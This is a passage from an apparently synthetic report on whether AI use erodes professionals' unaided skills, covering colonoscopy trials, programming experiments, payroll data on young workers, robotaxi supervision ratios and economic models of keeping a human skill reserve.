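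### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Mori also took part in a Norwegian trial that found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, who each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
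|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures are the share of examinations in which the doctor found an adenoma. The Norwegian figures are the share in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

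Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely for these doctors, but a smaller one is possible.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be temporary. A temporary effect would fit a habit of relying on the software somewhat better than a loss of skill, although doctors might also regain a lost skill with practice.

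The software hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may also never have come to depend on it. If so, their results can't show how dependence affects skill. Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been unenthusiastic about the software, and several disliked its sound signal. Zhou's hospital tried the same product for three months, found no benefit and stopped using it. The trial also left out the smallest polyps, which are the ones AI mostly helps doctors find. The less experienced doctors were on average almost two years into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Like the Polish study, the trial had no comparison group that never used AI.

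Another reassuring result comes from a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, described by Taishi Okumura and colleagues in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). Over three years, 53 doctors worked in both kinds of room, and the analysis compared 4,712 similar patients. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent even improved in the rooms without AI, which may be because they learned from the software or simply because three years had passed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, notes that some of the researchers had helped to develop the software.

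Two Oxford doctors, Henry and East, point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) that doctors in the Japanese study found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's group answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, too big for the software to make much difference, so the patients in the two kinds of room had probably differed. That is plausible, but if so, the study relied on matching patients in a way that hadn't made the groups alike.

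### Performance, confidence and opinion

In other fields, few researchers have tested professionals' unaided work both before and after they began using AI. Sánchez's review of the medical literature up to August 2026 found direct evidence of lost unaided skill only in the Polish study. It classes this evidence as a "signal", its label for a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. The airline pilots and accountants in the previous section had taken no earlier test, and they used older automation.

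Most experiments that measure unaided performance use students or volunteers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several. In one, high-school students with unrestricted AI help did better in maths practice than students who never had AI, but did worse than them once the help was removed. A version of the AI designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. In another, AI helped people while they used it, and researchers detected no later loss. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people who discussed news items with an AI over several weeks became worse at recognising fake items without the AI's help, but not at recognising real ones.

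*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. But they chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have asked more often. These experiments, like a programming trial in the next section, mostly involve people still learning a task. They are therefore better evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring skills than that it makes experts lose them.

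Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university in three waves over six months for *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. By the third wave, nearly all respondents used AI every day, and they reported less confidence that they could prove their answers to hard problems correct. This doesn't show that they lost skill, because people who had overrated their ability to check answers would report the same change if they became more realistic.

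The study's drop in accuracy from 95.2 to 47.8 per cent is the difference between the easiest and the hardest of four problems, not a decline over time. Participants could use ChatGPT on the problems, so their scores don't show what they could do alone. The waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left while others joined. Hümmer and colleagues had no control group, ran no statistical tests of the differences, and describe their results as exploratory.

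Opinion surveys are even less direct evidence about skill. Lenharo (2026), in the Nature article *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians in an American survey worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* reports a survey of how lung specialists in several countries saw the risk. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 319 office workers in which those who trusted AI more said they thought less critically when using it. Such answers may reflect real experience or what people have read about the Polish study.

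Self-reports can also understate the loss of skill. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not notice their own decline, or may play it down to make a good impression. The study therefore asked writers how much they still practised their skills. That is a more sensible question than whether their skills had declined, but the answers are still self-reported.

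### Calculators and general decline

People had similar worries about calculators. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews that pooled 79 and 54 classroom studies and found that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies, with more than 400,000 older adults, which found that those who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment.

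This is good evidence that people don't get worse at thinking whenever a machine does some of it for them. It is weaker evidence that professionals keep a skill they stop practising. The pupils' teachers kept giving them maths to do, whereas employers usually buy software so that staff can spend less time on the work. The study of older adults measured cognitive impairment, not whether people could still do their former jobs by hand, and people without such impairment may also find technology easier to use. But in a narrower study that Margondai and colleagues mention, people who habitually relied on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years.

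Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might erode skill more than a calculator does, because a language model can do all of the reasoning, while a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the person to decide what to calculate. They regard this as a hypothesis with little support so far.

AI may also teach professionals lasting skills, as it perhaps did for the better Japanese doctors. When the software draws a box around an adenoma that a doctor had overlooked, the doctor gets immediate feedback. The reply by Okumura's group also cites a study in which trainees who had learned with AI did better colonoscopies later. The software might therefore train doctors who search the screen before the box appears, but make those who wait for it careless.

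### Factories and public offices

Almost nothing is known about how AI changes the unaided skill of existing factory workers or officials. The field evidence that Margondai and colleagues review comes from medicine, aviation and software, and includes no study of a factory or public office. The paper mills Zuboff studied and Norsk Hydro's retired workers give reason to expect a loss of skill in factories, but nobody tested the workers before and after automation. The Allegheny County study did not test whether the call workers' own judgement had changed since they began using the program.

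A benefits office could fill this gap fairly cheaply. Before introducing an AI program, it could test its caseworkers on 50 old claims with known correct answers, then test them on 50 similar claims a year later without the program. If some offices started using the program a year after others, the later offices would provide the comparison group that the Polish study lacked. The caseworkers would know they were being tested, so a fall in their scores would be hard to blame on lack of effort.

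## Are supervisory jobs more secure, and who will be able to fill them later?

In the United States, employment in occupations exposed to AI has held up much better for experienced workers than for young ones. Workers who supervise a machine may have safer jobs than colleagues who only did the task it took over, but payroll records don't show who supervises a machine. Employers also aren't hiring the young workers who would have to replace today's supervisors.

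### What American payrolls show

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from the payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by a language model, then compared employment by age.

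Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

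The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a gap of 13 per cent after adjusting for events that affected whole firms. On the simpler measure in the 2026 version, the gap was 15 per cent at that time and has widened by about four points in a year. This was mostly because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Those already in these jobs didn't leave or lose them more often than before.

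Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from books, more easily than tacit knowledge. To test this, they rated each occupation's codified knowledge mainly by the education required, and its tacit knowledge mainly by the work experience and on-the-job training required. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations with more codified knowledge, and faster for mid-career and senior workers in occupations with more tacit knowledge. Only the result for tacit knowledge held when they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation.

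Education complicates the main finding too. Young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed group, but adjusting for education halves the gap to 9 points. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as the pandemic's disruption of their studies. Or AI may have hurt them because universities teach the codified knowledge that it reproduces. These explanations can't be separated using the payroll data, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

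Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. But by November 2022 they were roughly back to their pre-boom position relative to other occupations, and young workers' employment in them kept falling behind for more than three years afterward. A bigger worry is that ADP's clients may not be typical. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by only about 2 points in a national survey, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. The 2-point change could be due to chance.

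*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) quotes more cautious assessments from the OECD and the European Central Bank. The OECD thinks the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited". The European Central Bank mainly blames a cooling economy for weak youth employment in the euro area. Youth employment in information and communications technology there fell by 18.6 per cent in three years, but the bank says the evidence "does not yet allow this pattern to be attributed to generative AI".

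### Experienced workers and supervisors

Payroll records give a worker's age and occupation but not whether she reviews a machine's output, so on their own they can't show whether supervisory work makes a job more secure. A 45-year-old accountant, for example, may have a secure job because her clients trust her, or because she does her own work faster with AI.

The American study comes closest to this question by separating two kinds of AI use, based on the AI company Anthropic's classification of conversations with its Claude models. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do a task for them, but not where they mostly worked on it with Claude. The classification doesn't show whether anybody checked the result afterwards, so supervised and unsupervised work could look the same.

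Experienced workers may also be secure only while they keep their current jobs. Hiring and departures have both fallen for all age groups since 2022. Catrinescu cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that people with more than ten years' experience sent 30 per cent of applications for American entry-level jobs in May 2026, more than any other group. Some may have sent dozens each, but experience still doesn't seem to guarantee a new job at the same level.

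Supervisory work can be easy to move abroad. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, about half of Waymo's remote assistants work outside the United States and need only a local driving licence. Waymo still needs people for this work, but an assistant in Arizona has little protection if the company hires in the Philippines instead.

### How surgeons stopped needing help

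Supervisors usually learn the work by doing it under someone else. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to use new technology at work, observed traditional and robotic surgery at five sites for two years. He also conducted interviews on how surgeons learn at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) compares how residents, doctors training to be specialists, learn open and robotic surgery. In open surgery, residents help the surgeon and do more of the operation as they improve. This trained them well. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console and can manage without the resident. Residents get "ten to twenty times less practice", Beane told UC Santa Barbara.

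The practice they did get was worse. Medical Xpress (2018) describes surgeons who often criticized residents in public and repeatedly took the robot's controls away from them. One resident said that losing control of the robot left him "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap". In open surgery, a resident who makes a mistake usually keeps working in some way.

Only a minority of the residents became competent at robotic surgery. Those who did specialised in it early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed in the abstract, although the profession valued realistic practice. They also found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with less supervision than hospital policy required. Beane concludes that the profession was producing overspecialised surgeons and too few experts to meet demand.

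Residents had learned by helping, and the surgical robot made their help unnecessary. The robot makes no decisions, so this isn't automation in the usual sense, but the same could happen in a benefits office where new caseworkers used to start with simple claims that a program now handles. The office would have no simple claims left to train them on, even though nobody had decided to stop training them.

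### Learning with an AI assistant

Trainees in the hospitals Beane studied got too little of the work, but a junior programmer with an AI assistant may finish plenty of work and still learn little from it.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who programmed regularly, most of them professional or freelance developers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a software library (a collection of ready-made code) that they had never used before. Half, chosen at random, could ask for help from an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz about the library, without help from AI.

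The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that a supervisor of AI-written code most needs. The group without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them how the library fails.

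Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of working.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
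| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who used the AI to understand the library scored about as well as those who had no AI. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious to begin with. It isn't clear that telling the others to do the same would have raised their scores.

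The trial is good evidence of never-skilling on a small scale. It covered one library and lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up within a month of ordinary work. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the people without AI did better on average at every level of experience. Never-skilling can therefore affect experienced staff whenever they have to learn something new.

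Newer AI agents, which edit the code themselves, seem to have a similar effect. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small game. Students with an agent did better than students with a chatbot that gave only general snippets of code. But they understood their own code much less well and were hardly better at extending it without the agent. Most students with an agent scored highly on the first task, however little they had known beforehand, so an employer who saw only the finished game couldn't have told which of them understood it.

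Good results can also hide never-skilling in medicine. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) mention a hospital resident who struggled to explain the reasoning behind their flawless AI-written note. They also cite a survey in which 85.5 per cent of medical trainees used AI for clinical decisions or academic work, and 97.1 per cent had no formal teaching about it. In the logic-puzzle experiment described earlier (*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*), people's scores with AI overestimated how well they later did alone.

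AI may also change what juniors learn from their seniors. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 12 of 13 junior developers indicated that they no longer asked senior colleagues how to write a piece of code. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and the design of the whole system. Answering these questions might be a better use of a senior's time, since much of that knowledge is particular to the firm. But most also thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error.

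Some people do keep learning when they use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a site for competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement, except among people who had reached elite contests that ban AI. One explanation is that these contests, which most workplaces have no equivalent of, admit people who use AI to practise more and keep out those who use it to avoid practising.

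### A shortage that arrives late

If juniors stop learning, a firm may not notice for years, because it still has the seniors it trained earlier. Catrinescu models how this could happen, extending an earlier model of the "augmentation trap", which the next section explains.

In 2022, the model firm has juniors who do the codified half of its work and seniors who do the tacit half. AI then makes juniors 49 per cent more productive and seniors 19 per cent more productive. For the same work, the firm now needs only 67 per cent as many juniors (1/1.49) and 84 per cent as many seniors (1/1.19). It cuts back most on juniors and has more than enough seniors for now.

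AI suppliers meanwhile keep improving their models, which learn to do some of the work that used to require tacit knowledge. The firm gives this work to juniors with AI because they cost less than seniors, so it starts hiring juniors again after 2027. Juniors' share of all junior and senior staff rises from 58 per cent in 2022 to 66 per cent in 2035.

These juniors get a lot done but learn less. In the model, a junior becomes a senior only by practising without AI on work that the AI can't do well. By 2035 the firm produces new seniors at 36 per cent of the old rate, almost entirely because juniors hand so much work to the AI. Existing seniors keep retiring, and in 2032 the firm has fewer than it needs, so some of the hardest work goes undone or juniors do it badly. Replacing a senior also takes longer, since an average junior needed 4.9 years of unaided practice to become a senior in 2022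 but would need 9 years in 2035.

The key assumption is that AI gets its tacit ability from people who practise without it on work that matters, and that using the AI displaces this practice. As evidence, Catrinescu cites Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answered each other's questions, which provided training text for early language models. The site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models existed but sped up after ChatGPT appeared. It shows that people largely stopped discussing problems in public, but they may still be practising in private.

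Most of the model's numbers are not observations.

| Part of the model | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors' gain in productivity from AI | 49% | calibrated to experiments |
| Seniors' gain in productivity from AI | 19% | calibrated to experiments |
| Codified share of the firm's work in 2022 | 50% | assumed |
| Seniors who retire each year | 5% | assumed |
| Year when junior employment is lowest | 2027 | follows from an assumed pace of AI adoption |
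| Year when seniors run short | 2032 | calculated by the model |
| Work lost for lack of seniors | 1.5% in 2035, 9% in 2050 | calculated by the model |

Other plausible settings give a loss of 1.5 to 26 per cent in 2050. The model also fits the present only roughly. For mid-2026 it gives a gap of 8 per cent between juniors and seniors, while the payroll study found a gap of 19 per cent between exposed and less exposed young workers. A version with more powerful AI comes close to 19 per cent, but Catrinescu chose its setting to match that figure. In all versions the number of seniors has already fallen by 7 to 14 per cent, whereas in the payroll data it is flat or rising. Catrinescu accepts that the data so far would also fit a scenario in which suppliers' models don't absorb more tacit work, and the firm permanently needs fewer juniors but keeps its seniors.

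The model leaves out one way of learning that could change its result. A junior who works with AI and has to deal with the consequences of its mistakes may learn where it tends to fail, which supervisors need to know. Catrinescu considers this objection but does not resolve it. Shen and Tamkin's trial gives some support to each side. On average, AI users learned least about finding errors, but those who questioned the AI to understand its code did well.

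Firms can also anticipate a shortage of senior staff. IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure a future supply. Scarcity would raise the wages of senior staff, which would give other firms a reason to train their own, but the model leaves this out because it holds wages fixed. A firm can also hire seniors from a competitor, though this doesn't ease the shortage across the industry.

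### How many machines can one person supervise?

A shortage of future supervisors matters only if organisations still need them. Some people expect supervision to be a passing stage, because as machines improve, they need help less often and one person can look after more of them. On this view, training a new generation of supervisors would prepare people for jobs that are about to disappear.

The best public figures on supervisory staffing come from robotaxis. Waymo has 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car can reject their advice. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour that an assistant is on duty. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock would take roughly 290 employees working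 40-hour weeks, far fewer than the number of drivers a taxi company of the same size would need.

Both regulation and technology affect these numbers. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis, partly from concern about taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. A law that fixes the number of machines per supervisor protects supervisors' jobs even if the machines improve. The ratio also differs greatly between kinds of work. At the Philips shaver factory described earlier, several dozen workers per shift looked after 128 robot arms, or only a few arms each.

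A high ratio of cars to remote assistants doesn't prove that the cars rarely need help. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office asked, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether one assistant can cover 43 cars because the cars rarely need help or because each request takes only a few seconds to handle. A ratio that works on an ordinary day may also be too high for an emergency, as in the San Francisco blackout.

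Supervisors can add errors of their own, which strengthens the case for doing without them. Markey's office describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. However, Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the industry was wrong a year earlier to expect remote assistants to disappear soon, and that it is still wrong to expect this.

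Even if each supervisor can handle more machines, the number of jobs needn't fall. If Waymo had 30,000 cars and each assistant could cover 430 of them, it would still have about 70 assistants on duty. Supervisory jobs disappear only if the number of machines per supervisor grows faster than the total number of machines. That is more likely in a benefits office, where the number of claims stays fairly steady, than in a new, expanding industry.

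The remaining supervisors would mostly see unusual cases. An office could give all of these to a few people, who would then get plenty of practice. But a newcomer would have to start with the hardest claims, without the years of ordinary ones that taught her colleagues to recognize an unusual one. If the program improves enough before those colleagues retire, the office loses nothing by not having trained replacements. Otherwise it will need successors at once, and on Catrinescu's figures even an average junior in 2022 was almost five years away from becoming one.

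## When is it worth paying to keep human skill, and what preserves it?

In the earlier benefits office example, the supervisor caught 80 per cent of the program's errors, so supervision reduced errors overall if shocks took up more than about 5 per cent of the time. Now suppose that the supervisor has spent years approving the program's decisions and catches only 30 per cent of its errors, while still wrongly overriding 2 per cent of its good decisions.

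On a normal day, the program makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. He corrects 30 of them but adds 198 of his own, which leaves 268. In a shock, the program makes 3,000 errors, and he corrects 900 and adds 140, which leaves 2,240. Supervision now raises the error rate by 1.68 percentage points on a normal day and lowers it by only 7.6 points in a shock, so shocks have to fill about 18 per cent of the time, or 66 days a year, before supervision reduces total errors.

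| | Program alone | Supervisor catches 80% | Supervisor catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on a normal day | 1% | 2.18% | 2.68% |
| Errors in a shock | 30% | 7.4% | 22.4% |
| Errors overall if shocks fill 10% of the time | 3.9% | 2.7% | 4.7% |

If shocks fill a tenth of the time, the office makes the fewest errors with practised supervisors, more with full automation and the most with unpractised supervisors. Suppose it handles 120,000 claims a year and each error costs €200 to correct. Practised supervisors would save about 1,440 errors a year compared with full automation, or €288,000. That might pay for five caseworkers, who would have less than five minutes for each claim. Practised supervisors would save about 2,340 errors a year compared with unpractised ones, or €468,000. An office that is going to employ supervisors anyway can therefore afford to spend a lot on keeping them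 in practice.

### Better programs, weaker reserves

Spending on human skill gets harder to justify as automation improves. Gan and Gan (2026) explain why in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, where they model an organisation that uses both trained people and an automated checker to look for errors.

In their illustration, evidence of an error comes from three sources and adds up. An untrained person contributes 0.25 units, trained human skill contributes K units and the checker contributes C. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of good cases, it catches this share of errors:

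Φ(√(0.25 + K + C) − 1.645)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the number in brackets into a probability. With the weakest checker in the illustration (C = 2.25), the first unit of human skill raises detection from 47 to 59 per cent. With the strongest (C = 16), it raises detection from 99.1 to 99.4 per cent, which hardly justifies the cost of training. But if the checker fails and C drops to zero, the same unit raises detection from 13 to 30 per cent.

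Gan and Gan then calculate how much practice and training the organisation would choose if the checker were out of action a fifth of the time, usually in long spells. The table shows the results when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
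| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker has made no mistake by its own standards, because it foresees the loss of skill and pays for all the harm that missed errors cause. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the organisation with the weakest checker. During outages, however, it misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent for the other. An organisation will therefore let the skill go if it cares about its average, but it can't do so if it must never fall below a certain standard.

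Such a standard may be affordable. Requiring the organisation to catch at least half of all errors in any outage adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because it already has enough skill. With the strongest checker, the requirement adds about 15 per cent to the combined cost of errors, practice and training, but the total is still less than half of the total with the weakest checker. At least in this illustration, buying a better checker and spending some of the savings on practice is better than keeping a worse one.

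The numbers are invented, and a "period" could be a week or a year. The argument also depends on people and the checker being substitutes. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for instance by producing questions that only an expert can answer, and improving such a tool would give the organisation more reason to train people. The argument also assumes, optimistically, that the organisation bears all the harm. If it bears only 30 per cent, an organisation with the middle checker catches 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 per cent. Public agencies often bear little of the harm from a wrongful refusal, as the experience of the Michigan claimants showed.

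### Why promising to retrain is not enough

An office needs to keep some skill in reserve, because people it starts training after the program fails will be ready too late for the first decisions. Gan and Gan show how to calculate how much skill to keep.

Suppose an office needs 1 unit of skill to meet its standard, loses 10 per cent of its skill each month, and takes four months to train new staff. If it enters an outage with exactly 1 unit, it has 0.90 in the second month, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth. The new staff start contributing in the fifth. To still have 1 unit in the fourth month, the office has to start with 1/0.729, or about 1.372 units. In general, if a share q of the skill survives each period and training takes L periods, the office has to start with 1/q^(L−1) times the skill it needs.

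If the loss comes from people leaving, an office that needs ten qualified caseworkers would have to employ fourteen. If training took a year, it would have to employ thirty-two, which would be impractical. A trade that takes long to learn therefore needs a steady supply of trainees more than a large reserve, and Gan and Gan's formula counts people already in training when the outage begins. The reserve can also be smaller if the outage is short, or if doing claims by hand during it maintains the caseworkers' skill.

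The organisation could use cheaper substitutes for skill, such as delaying decisions that can wait or accepting more false alarms for a while. In the illustration, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent lifts detection at the start of an outage from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent for the organisation with the strongest checker. A benefits office could do this by sending more of its doubtful claims for full investigation, although somebody would have to investigate them and the claimants would have to wait.

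### The manager's three years and the worker's ten

Gan and Gan assume an organisation that takes a long view, but many managers will have moved on before a loss of skill matters. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models what happens when the person who decides how much AI to use doesn't bear the long-run cost.

In the model, skill grows with unaided work and fades with AI use, so a worker who uses AI half the time eventually has half the skill she could have had. If an AI tool helps novices and veterans equally, then under the settings of one of the paper's illustrations, a worker with a ten-year horizon does best to use it for an eighth of her work. Her output rises by 11 per cent at first. The gain shrinks as her skill fades, and after about seven years she produces less than she did before she had the tool. She ends up 1.6 per cent below her starting point. The choice is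 still sensible because seven years of higher output outweigh the small permanent loss that follows.

The trap arises when a manager decides how much the worker uses AI. In another illustration, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 26 per cent, whereas a worker planning for ten years would choose 14 per cent. The manager chooses more because he or she plans only for the years when AI's benefits outweigh the loss of skill. The worker's skill settles at 75 per cent of its potential under the manager's choice and 86 per cent under her own. If the difference in horizons is large enough, she is worse off over her career than if nobody had introduced AI, which is how Caosun and Aral define the trap.

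Catrinescu applies the same reasoning to a whole organisation. In every version of the model without apprenticeships, the manager's saving on wages is more than ten times the measurable cost of lost adaptability, when that cost is valued over the manager's short time horizon. The organisation bears the cost later, and no budget records it.

Lost skill may also be hard to recover. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who copy their more successful peers. In this model, a period of low prices can lead a population to rely on AI, and the reliance may continue after the price returns to its old level because people can no longer do as well without it. This gives an organisation a commercial reason to keep some skill, so that it can refuse a supplier's price rise.

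### Who gets the practice?

A firm with a limited budget for practice also has to choose which workers to spend it on. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) studies workers who are less productive than the AI. Involving them in the work lowers output now but builds skill that the firm can use when the AI fails.

If workers can't leave, the firm involves its least-skilled workers most. They have the most to learn, so an hour of practice adds more skill, and their low wages make that skill cheap. The firm wants someone who can take over in an outage, and it has no reason to train anybody beyond that level.

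If workers can leave, and firms all pay the same wage for the same skill, firms compete by offering jobs in which people learn. Practice then goes mostly to workers who are nearly as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their future wages most, which attracts them to these jobs. This result is clearest in the last period of the model, when the firm no longer needs anyone as a fallback. In earlier periods, firms offer practice both to attract workers and to maintain a fallback, and the outcome depends on how readily workers change jobs.

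The second case is worrying for a benefits office, because it would give interesting claims to the experienced caseworkers it wants to keep and leave newcomers to approve the program's output. Caosun and Aral find a similar division for a different reason. If a tool mostly replaces skill, novices rely on it most and practise least. In one illustration, workers who start with less than a third of their potential skill end up with none, while those who start with more reach their full potential.

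In Singh and colleagues' model, a worker also has to handle more of the work to keep her skill when the AI is more reliable, because she gets less practice from its failures. With the learning and forgetting rates in their illustrations, she keeps her skill if 57 per cent of the work goes through her when the AI fails 45 per cent of the time. If it fails only 5 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of the work has to go through her. Few firms would buy a reliable system and still send that much of the work through a worker.

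All of these models assume that using AI erodes skill at a steady rate, but the colonoscopy studies disagree about whether it does. If experienced people lose as little skill as the Norwegian doctors seemed to, the reserve costs little to maintain and the trap does little harm. Caosun and Aral also acknowledge that they leave out skills people may gain by using AI, such as judging its output.

### A bank's test for when not to automate

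*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the Spanish bank Santander's AI Lab, describes a protocol meant to make firms count these losses before they automate a job. Each job goes through five gates in order and then a final check. Each risk score runs from 0 to 1.

| Gate | The job passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | automation brings a net benefit of at least 15% | a person keeps the job |
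| Tacit knowledge | the risk score is below 0.70 | a person keeps the job |
| Resilience | the risk score is below 0.70 | a person keeps the job |
| Regulation | the risk score is below 0.70 | the machine acts and a person supervises |
| Trust and morale | the risk score is below 0.70 | the machine assists and a person decides |
| Final check | the weighted average of the four risk scores is below 0.60 | the machine acts and a person supervises |

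The tacit-knowledge score is:

0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Codifiability measures how much of the job someone could write down. It depends on how much expert judgement the job needs, how many cases are exceptions and how good the documentation is. Irreversibility is higher when the job requires more experience and training, and when only a few people hold the knowledge. Criticality depends on how serious errors are and how many other tasks rely on this one. In the paper's examples, invoice entry scores 0.00 and is automated under the protocol. Approving major designs scores 0.80, so senior architects keep that job. An ordinary cost comparison would have favoured automating both.

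The lab's experts chose the weights by consensus, and small changes to them can reverse a decision. Suppose a job scores 0.9 on the part that nobody can codify, 0.5 on irreversibility and 0.6 on criticality. Its total is 0.69, so it can be automated. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which seem just as reasonable, the total is 0.725 and a person keeps the job. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues checked how far the thresholds could move before the decisions in their four examples changed, but those examples are stylised and none has a total this close to a threshold.

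Some of the inputs are questionable too. Raising the documentation rating from lowest to highest lowers the tacit-knowledge score by 0.11, so a manager could get a job past the gate by commissioning a longer manual, even though no manual can capture the tacit part of the job. More strangely, the resilience score falls by about 0.17 if the worker detects new kinds of threat. The job then counts as less risky to automate, which makes it easier to replace someone a resilient organisation would want to keep.

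The protocol also adds up decisions across a whole process. It gives a warning of "automation debt" when machines handle at least 80 per cent of the working time, unless the law requires a person at some step. In the paper's example, a bank automates four of the five steps in issuing a loan, and a regulation requires a person to supervise the fifth. This requirement removes the warning, because Rodríguez Arias and colleagues count the supervisor as a point from which the bank could recover.

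A legal requirement guarantees that somebody is there, but not that they can still judge a loan. The Polish counsellors, for example, had formal authority over every profile but changed very few. Under this rule, a bank that voluntarily keeps a well-practised underwriter gets the warning, while a bank whose underwriter signs everything because the law requires a signature does not. It would make more sense to cancel the warning only if the person had recently passed a test of unaided work.

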